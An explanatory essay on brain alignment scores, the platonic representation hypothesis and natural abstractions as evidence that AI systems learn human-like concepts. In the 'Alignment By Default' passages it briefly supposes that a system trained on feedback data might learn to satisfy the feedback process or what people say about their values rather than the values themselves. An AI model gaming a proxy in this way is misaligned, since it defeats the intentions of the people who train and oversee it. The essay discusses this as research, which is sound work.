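# Brain alignment scores as evidence for human-like concepts in AI systems

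## What does a brain alignment score measure, and what is it taken to show?

A brain alignment score measures how closely the internal activity of an artificial neural network corresponds to recorded brain activity when the network and the brain are given the same pictures, sounds or sentences. Neuroscientists devised such scores to find out which computer models best describe the brain. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, traces the modern work to 2014. That year, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the middle and late layers of image-classifying networks match middle and late visual areas in macaque monkeys, and another group found a word-by-word match between early language models and the brains of people reading a story.

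People have since used the scores as evidence in a larger dispute about whether AI systems learn the concepts that people use, and whether that is a reason to expect them to understand or share human values. The word "alignment" causes confusion here, because AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, while brain alignment is a statistical relation between two sets of measurements. A brain alignment score by itself doesn't show whether a system is safe. Many of the networks that neuroscientists test only label photographs and have no goals.

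### One experiment from start to finish

In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used recordings of three people listening to podcast stories in a scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the slow changes in blood oxygen that neural activity produces in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The voxels in this study were 2.6 mm wide, and the scanner took a reading every two seconds. Each person heard about 95 stories over 20 hours, which gave about 33,000 readings per voxel. The researchers used three more stories only for testing. The listeners heard two of these five times and the third ten times, and the researchers averaged the responses across repeats.

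Next the researchers ran the transcripts of the same stories through language models, including Meta's OPT family, and saved the activity of every layer at every word. A layer of the 30-billion-parameter OPT model has 7,168 units, so each word in its context becomes a list of 7,168 numbers. Such a list is called a representation, which is the pattern of internal activity, written as a vector, that a model or a brain produces for a given input. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the researchers matched the lists to the scanner's readings at four delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, giving 28,672 predictors for each reading.

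Then comes the regression. For one voxel, let *y* be its column of readings and *X* the table of predictors. Ridge regression picks the weights

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large weights. With almost as many predictors as readings, a regression without the penalty would mostly fit noise. The researchers repeated this for every voxel, every layer and every person. Neuroscientists call the fitted regression an encoding model.

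Finally, the researchers ran the test stories through the language model, applied the weights they already had, and correlated each voxel's predicted response with its recorded one. The layer's score is the average of these correlations over the whole cortex and all three people. In the OPT models, the highest-scoring layer was about three quarters of the way up.

The score depends on the brain data as well as on the model. When Antonello and colleagues trained the regression on ten times as many stories, using the same smallest OPT model, performance rose by 122%. This alone makes it hard to compare raw scores from different laboratories.

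In vision, the best-known version of the procedure is Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes its early form. Monkeys looked at 2,560 images for a tenth of a second each while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4, a middle visual area, and 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late one. For each site, the researchers fitted a regression to predict its responses from model activity, using 90% of the images, and tested it on the other 10%. They repeated this ten times. The neural score for each area is the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses across its sites. For most models, they used whichever layer predicted best.

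The overall ranking, though, averaged the two neural scores with two others, which measured how well the model reproduced the pattern of people's successes and mistakes in naming objects, and how well it matched the time when the object's category becomes readable from monkey IT. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) reports that differences in behaviour explained 95.25% of the variance in the average, while neural predictivity explained only 33.33%. A model could therefore rank highly more because of its behaviour than because of its match to brain recordings. Brain-Score has since grown to dozens of neural and behavioural measurements, for language as well as vision.

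### Noise ceilings, and three ways to report one result

If a person hears the same story twice, the scanner gives two different recordings. No model can predict that difference from the story, so even a perfect model stays below a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get on the noisy test data. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the expected score of the model that actually generated the responses, given unlimited training data.

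Antonello and colleagues estimated the ceiling of each voxel from the story that their listeners heard ten times:

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + NP / (N × SP))

SP is the signal power, the part of the variance that the story could in principle explain; NP is the noise power; and N is the number of repeats. If a voxel's noise has ten times the variance of its signal, a perfect model would correlate at 0.30 with a single recording and at 0.71 with the average of ten. A raw score of 0.30 would therefore be the best possible for a single recording, but less than half the maximum for the average.

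Some researchers instead estimate the ceiling from other people's brains. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), for example, uses the correlation between different listeners. This is a different quantity, because it counts responses that are reliable in only one person as noise. Ceiling estimates are also unreliable where the signal is weak. In some voxels, Antonello and colleagues' scores exceeded the ceiling by chance, and they replaced every ceiling below 0.25 with 0.25 to keep the ratios from becoming too large.

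Laboratories can correctly report the same result as different scores. Suppose a model reaches a raw correlation of 0.30 at a site with a ceiling of 0.50. One laboratory might report 0.30, while another divides by the ceiling and reports 0.60. A third might use variance explained, which is the square of the correlation. The model explains 0.09 of the variance and a perfect model would explain 0.25, so this laboratory reports the ratio, 0.36. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell how it was calculated.

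Brain alignment scores are sometimes ratios of variances and sometimes ratios of correlations, and the two are sometimes confused. The sample output in Brain-Score's installation guide shows a raw value of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076, which is the ratio of variances; the ratio of correlations would be 0.276. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model of whole-brain responses to films, divides correlations and reports the average, 0.54, as 54% of the explainable variance. A ratio of correlations has to be squared to give a ratio of variances, and 0.54 squared is about 0.29.

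### Comparing arrangements

An encoding model has a good deal of freedom, since the fitted weights can amplify a faint signal in the network and drop a strong one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no weights at all. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, lay out the procedure. The researcher takes the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes in a brain region and computes a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli, commonly 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. These values fill a table. The researcher builds the same kind of table from a layer of the model and correlates the two:

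RSA = corr( D_brain(i, j), D_model(i, j) ), over all pairs i < j

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares similarity structure, meaning which inputs a system represents as close together and which as far apart. The comparison runs over pairs of stimuli, so nobody has to decide which voxel corresponds to which unit. A hundred pictures give 4,950 pairs. The brain and the model may both represent a spaniel as close to a wolf and far from a kettle, even though no unit in the model resembles any voxel in the brain.

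Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into wide use for comparing networks. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two representations, with one row per input and each column shifted to an average of zero. In its linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It equals the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, one per system, with dot products between inputs as the entries. The name does not quite pin down the number, since statisticians have several estimators for the quantity underneath, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the choice can change the score a lot.

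The mutual nearest-neighbour score is more forgiving. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used it to compare AI models with one another. For each input *i*, let S_A(i) be its *k* nearest neighbours in one representation and S_B(i) its *k* nearest in the other. The score is

average over i of |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

With *k* = 10, an image contributes 0.6 to the score if six of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. Among 1,000 images, two unrelated representations would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues justify the measure's looseness by arguing that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much.

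Each score is sensitive to some changes in a representation but not to others. A rotation, for example, mixes the units but preserves every distance between inputs.

| Score | Changes that leave it as it was | Changes that move it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | Rotation; uniform rescaling; extra model dimensions that the brain site does not need, given enough data for the fit | Loss of information on which the site's responses depend |
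| RSA (with Euclidean distances) and linear CKA | Rotation; uniform rescaling; units that never vary | Stretching some dimensions more than others; adding active dimensions |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation; uniform rescaling; differences among distant inputs; the order of the *k* neighbours | A change in which inputs are nearest |

The table needs two qualifications. First, *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that RSA is unaffected by rotation only if the dissimilarity measure it uses is also unaffected. The common choice, 1 minus the correlation, does not strictly meet this condition, though it does remove differences in a pattern's overall level. Second, RSA and CKA are sensitive to unequal stretching, which can lower a score for reasons that have little to do with content. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicated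 or redundant features are enough to lower raw CKA between networks that match exactly in a weaker sense.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that if linear remixing of the units can't change a score, then every representation with as many independent units as there are inputs gets the same score. Encoding models allow nearly as much freedom to remix units, so their scores are informative only when measured on held-out data.

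The measures can disagree sharply. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine a system with signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and another with the proportions reversed. The two systems hold the same information, and they come out as identical under regression but very dissimilar under RSA. Both results are correct, because regression measures what one can read out of a system, while RSA measures what dominates its activity.

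### From a score to trustworthy values

These scores are defined without reference to concepts, but the wider argument depends on concepts. A human-like concept is an internal category that groups cases as people do, including new and unusual cases, and that plays the same role in inference and action. For example, people count arsenic, a death cap mushroom and a large enough overdose of paracetamol as poison. They infer that anyone who swallows poison will fall ill, and they keep it away from children. A system whose category was only "bottles with a skull on the label" would sort most photographs of household goods as people do, but it would not count the mushroom as poison.

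Inferring from a brain alignment score that an AI system is trustworthy involves five claims. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs a premise that the score does not provide.

1. *The model's activity holds information that predicts brain responses.* An encoding score measures this directly, for the inputs in the test. To say it of language or vision in general, one has to add that the test inputs were really new and varied enough to stand for the rest.

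2. *The model and the brain share a similarity structure.* Researchers often move here straight from prediction: Antonello and colleagues write that an encoding model which predicts accurately across new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain". The step needs the premise that the regression keeps the model's own arrangement of inputs more or less intact, and does not assemble its predictions from a small corner of the activity. A researcher who uses RSA or CKA avoids that premise but has to suppose that a few dominant dimensions do not account for the whole match.

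3. *The model and people share concepts.* The added premise is that the arrangement of the tested inputs settles how each system would sort the untested ones, the odd and borderline cases among them, and also what each system does with its categories.

4. *Any capable learner would form these concepts.* This requires a view about causes: that the match comes from the structure of the world, and not from the fact that people wrote the text, took the photographs and chose the training tasks. Two hypotheses offer such a view. The platonic representation hypothesis holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and objectives. On the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world has low-dimensional summaries which people use as concepts and which most capable learners would also find.

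5. *The system's values can be trusted.* Here the missing premise concerns motivation. A system may have the concept of harm, and the argument must add that its goals are framed in such concepts and that it pursues those goals as people intend, in new situations too. Muttenthaler and colleagues make a more cautious suggestion, that bringing a model's representations closer to people's could at least prepare the ground for more targeted work on its values.

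## How is brain similarity used as evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis?

The platonic representation hypothesis offers a reason to think that any capable learner would form the same concepts, which would not follow just from a model and a brain sharing them. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2024 to explain why AI models with different designs and training data come to represent things in similar ways.

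Huh and colleagues start from a single world that people record in different ways, such as photographs and text. To predict either kind of record well, a model has to learn regularities in the world that produced it. As vision and language models improve, their representations should therefore converge on the same statistical model of the events behind the data. Huh and colleagues call this shared model the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. Isola says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

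The platonic representation hypothesis claims that strong models represent data in similar ways and that their shared representation is a model of reality. Brains could be relevant to both claims because a brain is a capable learner that no engineer designed.

### The evidence from AI models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each one solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. They then computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places. By this measure, models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

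The sample was lopsided, though, because 61 of the 78 models were ResNets, an older type of image network. One was untrained, and researchers had trained the other 60 on dozens of different image collections, some synthetic. Training on natural photographs may partly explain why two of these networks agree, and it would also make them better at the tasks.

Two models trained on the same data may agree only because they learned the same quirks of that data. This explanation is less likely when a vision model agrees with a language model, because one learns from images and the other from text. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. They then checked whether pictures that a vision model represented as similar had captions that a language model also represented as similar. Language models that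 were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

The highest agreement that Huh and colleagues report in this comparison is 0.16 out of a possible 1. A picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. The researchers searched all pairs of layers for the best match, which raises the chance level somewhat. The agreement is therefore real but small, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference that needs explaining.

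The result also depends on how one measures it. With CKA, the researchers found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. When they represented each caption by its last token (a word or piece of a word) rather than the average over all its tokens, they found no strong agreement. Later, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reported that correcting the scores for the effects of model size removed most of the global convergence but left the agreement about near neighbours.

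Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most of what people encounter does not translate so easily. The paper's results fit this objection, since agreement rose when Huh and colleagues used longer and more detailed captions.

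### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three causes, including the multitask scaling hypothesis and the capacity hypothesis. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that has to do many tasks has fewer to choose from. The capacity hypothesis is that large models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, while small models may be unable to express it and may settle on different compromises.

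Size alone could also make networks diverge, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, some of them needlessly complicated. Huh and colleagues respond with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that deep networks favour simple fits to the data and that larger networks do so more strongly. The capacity argument therefore depends heavily on this bias.

All three causes would make agreement grow, but they don't establish that the models agree about the world rather than about a large and popular set of training data. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the agreement is about the world.

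### From co-occurrence to a single kernel

The argument concerns an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. For each type of data, such as pictures or text, a deterministic, one-to-one function maps every event to an observation. This means that an event always produces the same picture and the same text, and no two events share a picture or a text.

Now consider a contrastive learner, a model that learns by telling two kinds of pairs apart. In a positive pair, the two observations occurred close together in time. In a negative pair, each was drawn at random. The learner assigns a vector f(x) to each observation and judges a pair by the inner product of its two vectors. Training pushes this inner product towards the log odds that the pair is positive, and Bayes' rule gives those odds:

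log [ P(positive | a, b) / P(negative | a, b) ] = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + c

Here P(a, b) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and *c* is a constant that depends on the mix of positive and negative pairs. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose kettles make up 1% of observations and steam 2%. By chance, 0.02% of pairs would combine a kettle with steam. If the real figure is 0.1%, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

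A learner that reaches the optimum therefore satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

for every pair. The full table of inner products is called a kernel, and it records the learner's similarity structure. Not every table of numbers can arise from inner products, but Huh and colleagues prove that this one can if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that different pairs of events don't vary too much in how often they occur together.

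The last step connects the types of data. Because observation is one-to-one, a picture is only a new label for an event. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two matching sentences. The PMI is the same in all three cases:

⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)⟩ − c_Y

So a vision learner and a language learner that never share any data arrive at the same kernel, up to a constant.

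Huh and colleagues tried a version of this on real colour data. They counted which pixel colours occur near each other in small photographs, and separately took language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both produced roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. Colour is a favourable case, though, because both photographs and text contain a good deal of information about it.

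The proof is sound for its idealised world, but its conclusion about different types of data depends almost entirely on the one-to-one assumption, under which pictures and sentences are the same data set with different labels. Real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but which no image conveys. Conversely, a description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. They suggest a weaker hypothesis for such cases, in which two representations agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

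*Reality and Practice*, a philosophical reply presented in 2026, points out that the learners converge on a co-occurrence statistic of the process that generates the data, and that the Platonic interpretation is an addition to the mathematics. A table of PMI values records which things occur together, but not which causes which. The values also depend on where the learner has been, so the derivation requires learners to sample the same events at the same rates. Someone who had seen steam only in kitchens would place it near kettles, while someone who had seen it only in Iceland might place it near geysers. Their kernels would differ even if both had perfect senses and unlimited data.

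### The passage on brains

Huh and colleagues discuss brains in one paragraph, headed "Models are increasingly aligning to brains". They cite 2014 work by Yamins and colleagues on monkey vision, along with later studies, but recorded no brain activity and computed no brain alignment scores themselves. They explain the alignment by saying that brains and machines face the same fundamental problem of efficiently extracting the structure in images, text and sounds. They add that evolution shaped human vision to segment scenes and to detect and classify objects, which engineers also train networks to do.

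The inference from brain similarity to the platonic representation hypothesis has several steps. Brains and models face the same problem, which has few good solutions. Both have found a good one, so their solutions are probably similar. The last step is that the solutions are similar because both are models of reality. The cited studies are mostly evidence for the similarity, but one complicates the last step. Huh and colleagues report that Conwell and colleagues (2022) found that training data plays a large role in how well networks match brains. If so, the contents of the data may explain some of what the hypothesis attributes to the reality behind the data.

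Later papers have cited the brain more confidently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence between models "(and even the human brain!)" as "already overwhelming", though it notes that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to.

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) use the brain to test the hypothesis, and they observe that Huh and colleagues mention it only in passing. They reason that if models approach a representation of reality as they improve, and if brains hold that representation too, then whatever makes models converge should also make them match brains better. Larger and more capable models should therefore match brains better, as should models trained on more tasks and models that combine several types of data. They compared these predictions with 25 fMRI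 studies and judge the evidence supportive overall, although some findings on size and training conflict.

Turning the argument into predictions improves it, but a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if rival hypotheses predict something different. A better model of human-made pictures and text might match human brains more closely whether or not all capable learners converge.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

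To argue that systems facing the same problem will reach similar solutions, Huh and colleagues need a reason to think that good solutions are few. They take one from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, whose contravariance principle they equate with their own multitask argument. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) calls task A harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B, which means the harder task cannot have more solutions. It contrasts sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories with telling apart two simple shapes on a grey background. Many different kinds of network could tell the shapes apart, so there is little reason to expect any particular one to resemble a visual system.

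Cao and Yamins add a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories. Networks trained only to label photographs predict the responses of neurons in the monkey visual system. Untrained networks, layers matched to the wrong brain area, and idealised models with perfect information about each object's category all predict these responses less well. They argue that the trained networks' success would be a wild coincidence if the training task had nothing to do with it.

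I think the principle itself is weaker than its use here suggests.

Cao and Yamins call the principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions a tautology. It limits only the number of solutions, not how different they can be. If ten designs solve an easy task and two of them also solve a harder one, those two may be the least alike of the ten. Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They also describe cases in which several designs would have worked and evolution happened to produce only one. In those cases, they would not expect a model that solves the task to look like the brain.

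Yamins and Aran Nayebi have since proved a more precise version in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two networks that already match under a linear map at two adjacent layers, and work out how many individual units must then match one to one. The guaranteed share is

m / d

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number that the task forces the layer to use. If the layer has only the units it needs, all of them match. If it has ten times as many, the theorem guarantees a match for only a tenth. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal networks on hard tasks, but they also write that it is "not obvious how strongly" correlations between models and brains license the inference. The theorems do not establish that a brain or a large language model is anywhere near minimal.

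This is in some tension with the capacity hypothesis. The guarantee weakens as a network grows beyond what its task requires, whereas Huh and colleagues expect larger models to converge more. The simplicity bias would have to compensate for the weaker guarantee.

### Applying the argument to brains

Human senses lose some information about the world. For example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, and people cannot see infrared. Under the weaker hypothesis that Huh and colleagues suggest, the representations in a brain and a model could match only to the extent that their inputs share information.

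fMRI loses information as well, but this affects what researchers can measure and not what the brain has learned. A voxel averages over a great many neurons and several seconds, so it can hide real differences between a brain and a model, while noise can hide real agreement. The difficulty arises even between people. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), which looks for a geometry common to different people's fMRI recordings, lists noise, limited data and variation in anatomy and function among the obstacles. Success there would not settle much about AI, since people have similar bodies and similar genes.

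Brains also have to keep animals alive, and *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) emphasises that animals' neural representations capture the aspects of the environment that are relevant to them. (*Umwelt* is a biological term for the world as a particular kind of animal experiences it.) A person has good reason to distinguish hundreds of faces but little reason to distinguish hundreds of pebbles, although the pebbles are just as real. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems optimised for many tasks, and they accept that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts detached from reality. Brains do perform many tasks, but these are the ones that helped animals survive, and they needn't be a representative sample of all the tasks possible in the world.

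*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measures how consistently a group of brains represents each picture, and how consistently a group of vision models does. The two sets of scores showed little correlation, even for the late visual areas whose role is closest to classifying objects. If brains and models were approaching the same representation, one might expect the pictures that brains represent consistently to be the ones that models represent consistently. The result counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because noise in the recordings could account for some of the mismatch.

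### Could shared human-made data explain the match?

Even a close match between a model and a brain would not show what caused it. People chose what to photograph, wrote the captions and other training text, and designed the training tasks. Language studies also use human brains for the comparison. A model might therefore match a brain because it learned from data that similar brains produced, and a capable learner without that data might represent the world differently.

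Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, develop this objection. They accept that representations of text, images, sounds and brain activity share a structure, but deny that it must be the fundamental structure of reality. In their view, words occur together because people experience the corresponding things together, and the same is true of pixels and sounds. The world still shapes the data, but through human experience.

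They use dragons as an example. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" both lie close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons lie close to pictures of serpents and monsters, even though no dragon caused this agreement. Huh and colleagues could reply that a story about a dragon counts as an event, because they allow an "event" to be anything that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. But this makes human imagination part of Z, and a learner that had never encountered human culture would have no reason to converge on that part.

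*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity that remains between language models after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often set out to build systems that reason and perform as people do, a bias that could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Engineers also favour designs that run well on the available hardware, which makes models more alike for reasons unrelated to the world they represent.

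The objection is weaker for vision than for language. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) covers 162 vision models and measures how universal each model's dimensions are, meaning how far they recur in other models. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in macaque IT (r = 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.76). The proposed explanation is that the same visual world shapes both models and brains. Macaques don't learn to see from captions or the internet, so human-made training data cannot explain the monkeys' side of the match. There is still some human influence, however, since people took the photographs that trained the models, and macaques have eyes much like ours. Language has no comparable check because both the text and the brains are human.

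## How is brain similarity used as evidence for natural abstractions?

The platonic representation hypothesis is about whole representations. People who work on AI alignment often cite the same findings as support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, a related idea about concepts such as "tree" and "wheel" that the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a few years earlier. Under this hypothesis, the world abstracts well, people's concepts are the resulting abstractions, and most other capable learners would find them too.

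The world abstracts well if only a small fraction of a thing's details matter far away from it. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. Listing the position and velocity of every atom would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful of properties, such as its shape and how it turns, are enough to predict how it will affect other things. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) explains why the other details don't matter at a distance. The exact positions of a tree's molecules affect the surrounding air, but the air's unpredictable motion soon swamps the effect, so someone across a field can't use those positions to predict anything.

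Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, even though countless categories would fit them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that babies must have almost entirely worked out which meanings are possible before they hear the word.

Other learners should converge on the same summaries because their capacity is limited. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would not need the concept of a tree. A real system has to compress, and it benefits from keeping whatever affects distant things.

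The natural abstraction hypothesis does not require everyone to have the same concepts. A person who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects that person to learn it quickly after arriving somewhere snowy. He also expects natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. A gear's rotation speed and its temperature would both qualify, but an arbitrary weighted mixture of the two would not. These qualifications make the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. One critic on the forum LessWrong asked what would count as strong evidence against it, if finding systems with different concepts does not.

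### Finding human concepts inside an AI system

An AI system's concepts may differ from those of the people who use it. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of the system's model correspond to the things people care about. Suppose a hospital wants a system to keep patients healthy, and the system predicts medical records using thousands of internal variables, none of them labelled "health". To state the goal in terms of patients' health rather than the contents of their records, engineers have to find which variables track health.

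If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, finding a human concept inside an AI model should be easier, because some fairly simple part of the model ought to match it. *Convergence of abstractions*, by the research group Dovetail, describes one possible use of such a match. If a system's model of the world represented human values accurately enough, engineers could build a simpler optimiser around it and point the optimiser at that representation. Dovetail calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence. AISafety.info mentions activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, as a crude existing technique of this type.

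*Alignment By Default* considers whether this could happen without any special effort. Wentworth points out that a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people would contain all the information about their values, but nobody could easily find the values in it. Concepts seem easier to find in neural networks trained to predict, where a single neuron or direction in the network's activity sometimes responds to trees. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of such systems would develop a similarly simple representation of human values.

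The next stage is to train a system on data about what people want. This data is only a proxy for people's values, so the system might learn to satisfy the process that produced the data. Wentworth hopes the system would instead use its existing model of human values, because this is an easy way to score well. The data would have to be good enough to favour that model and noisy enough to hide the details of how people collected it. He accepts that such data may not exist. He put the chance of success at this stage at 10–20% if the earlier stage worked, and at about 10% for the whole path.

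A later overview of the hypothesis on the Alignment Forum was sceptical, because a system that can form the concept of human values can presumably also form the concept of what people say about their values, which would predict human feedback better. Wentworth replied that his 70% estimate had been about the things people care about, and that he would now raise it to at least 85%. He was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures. The original post uses the phrase "human values", so this looks like a narrower claim. It also leaves open whether a system that has the concept of a value would pursue that value.

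### Natural latents

Ontology identification requires a translation between two models of the world. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be certain that such a translation exists.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent, a variable that the agent infers but does not observe. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents, but each latent Λ has to account for everything that connects the two parts. Once Λ is known, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂:

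P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. A natural latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to recover it:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any small region, and once someone knows the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant one.

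By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of whichever mediating latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice can recover her latent from either part alone, the two parts share it, so Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so the guarantee holds only if Alice's latent can be computed from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

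An example shows how this works when the conditions hold only approximately. A bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Alice draws a coin and flips it ten times, then ten more. Her latent is the kind of coin. It satisfies mediation exactly, because once she knows the kind, she learns nothing about the second ten flips from the first ten.

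It also comes very close to redundancy. If a batch has eight heads, the odds are 531,441 to 1 that the coin is the kind that favours heads. A batch with five heads leaves her with no idea, but this happens only about once in 670 batches. Averaged over all possible results, a batch leaves about 0.0027 bits of uncertainty out of the original 1 bit. The approximate form of the theorem then limits how uncertain Alice's latent can be for someone who knows Bob's:

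H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.005 bits

The two ε terms are the errors in mediation and redundancy. Bob may never have thought about kinds of coin and might only have kept a count of the heads in the first batch, but Alice's concept can still be inferred from his count almost perfectly.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. They ask how well the bias determines the median flip, which shows whether a batch was mostly heads or mostly tails. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median is not a natural latent, though, because a batch with 900 heads makes another batch with about 900 heads likely, and "mostly heads" does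 not capture this. The bias explains the whole connection between the batches, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly.

Some parts of the world have no natural latent between them. For example, the heights of a parent and an adult child are correlated, but no quantity that can be computed exactly from either height alone explains the correlation. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity computed from one part always equals a quantity computed from the other, and the parts are independent given that quantity.

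### Objections to the theory

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a critique of Wentworth's programme in March 2023, before the work on natural latents took its present form. They separated the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. The theorems at the time gave little support to the first claim. None implied that learners would learn natural abstractions, that these abstractions form a discrete set, or that they are small compared with the systems they summarise. Wentworth mostly agreed, and said he had been overexcited when he called one of these points basically proven.

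They disagreed more about how to divide the world into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are always both on the left or both on the right. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass shows which side they are on, so the redundancy disappears even though the particles have not changed.

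Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which strongly favours some divisions over others. The critics were not convinced, because it is reasonable physics to describe many particles by their centre of mass. *Natural Latents* does not settle the matter, since it assumes that the agents can agree on a division. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a related criticism and acknowledges its overlap with an earlier post arguing that natural abstractions depend on the observer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum extends the objection to thermodynamics, where physicists have to choose how coarsely to describe a system. This is awkward for the theory, because its standard example is the temperature of a gas.

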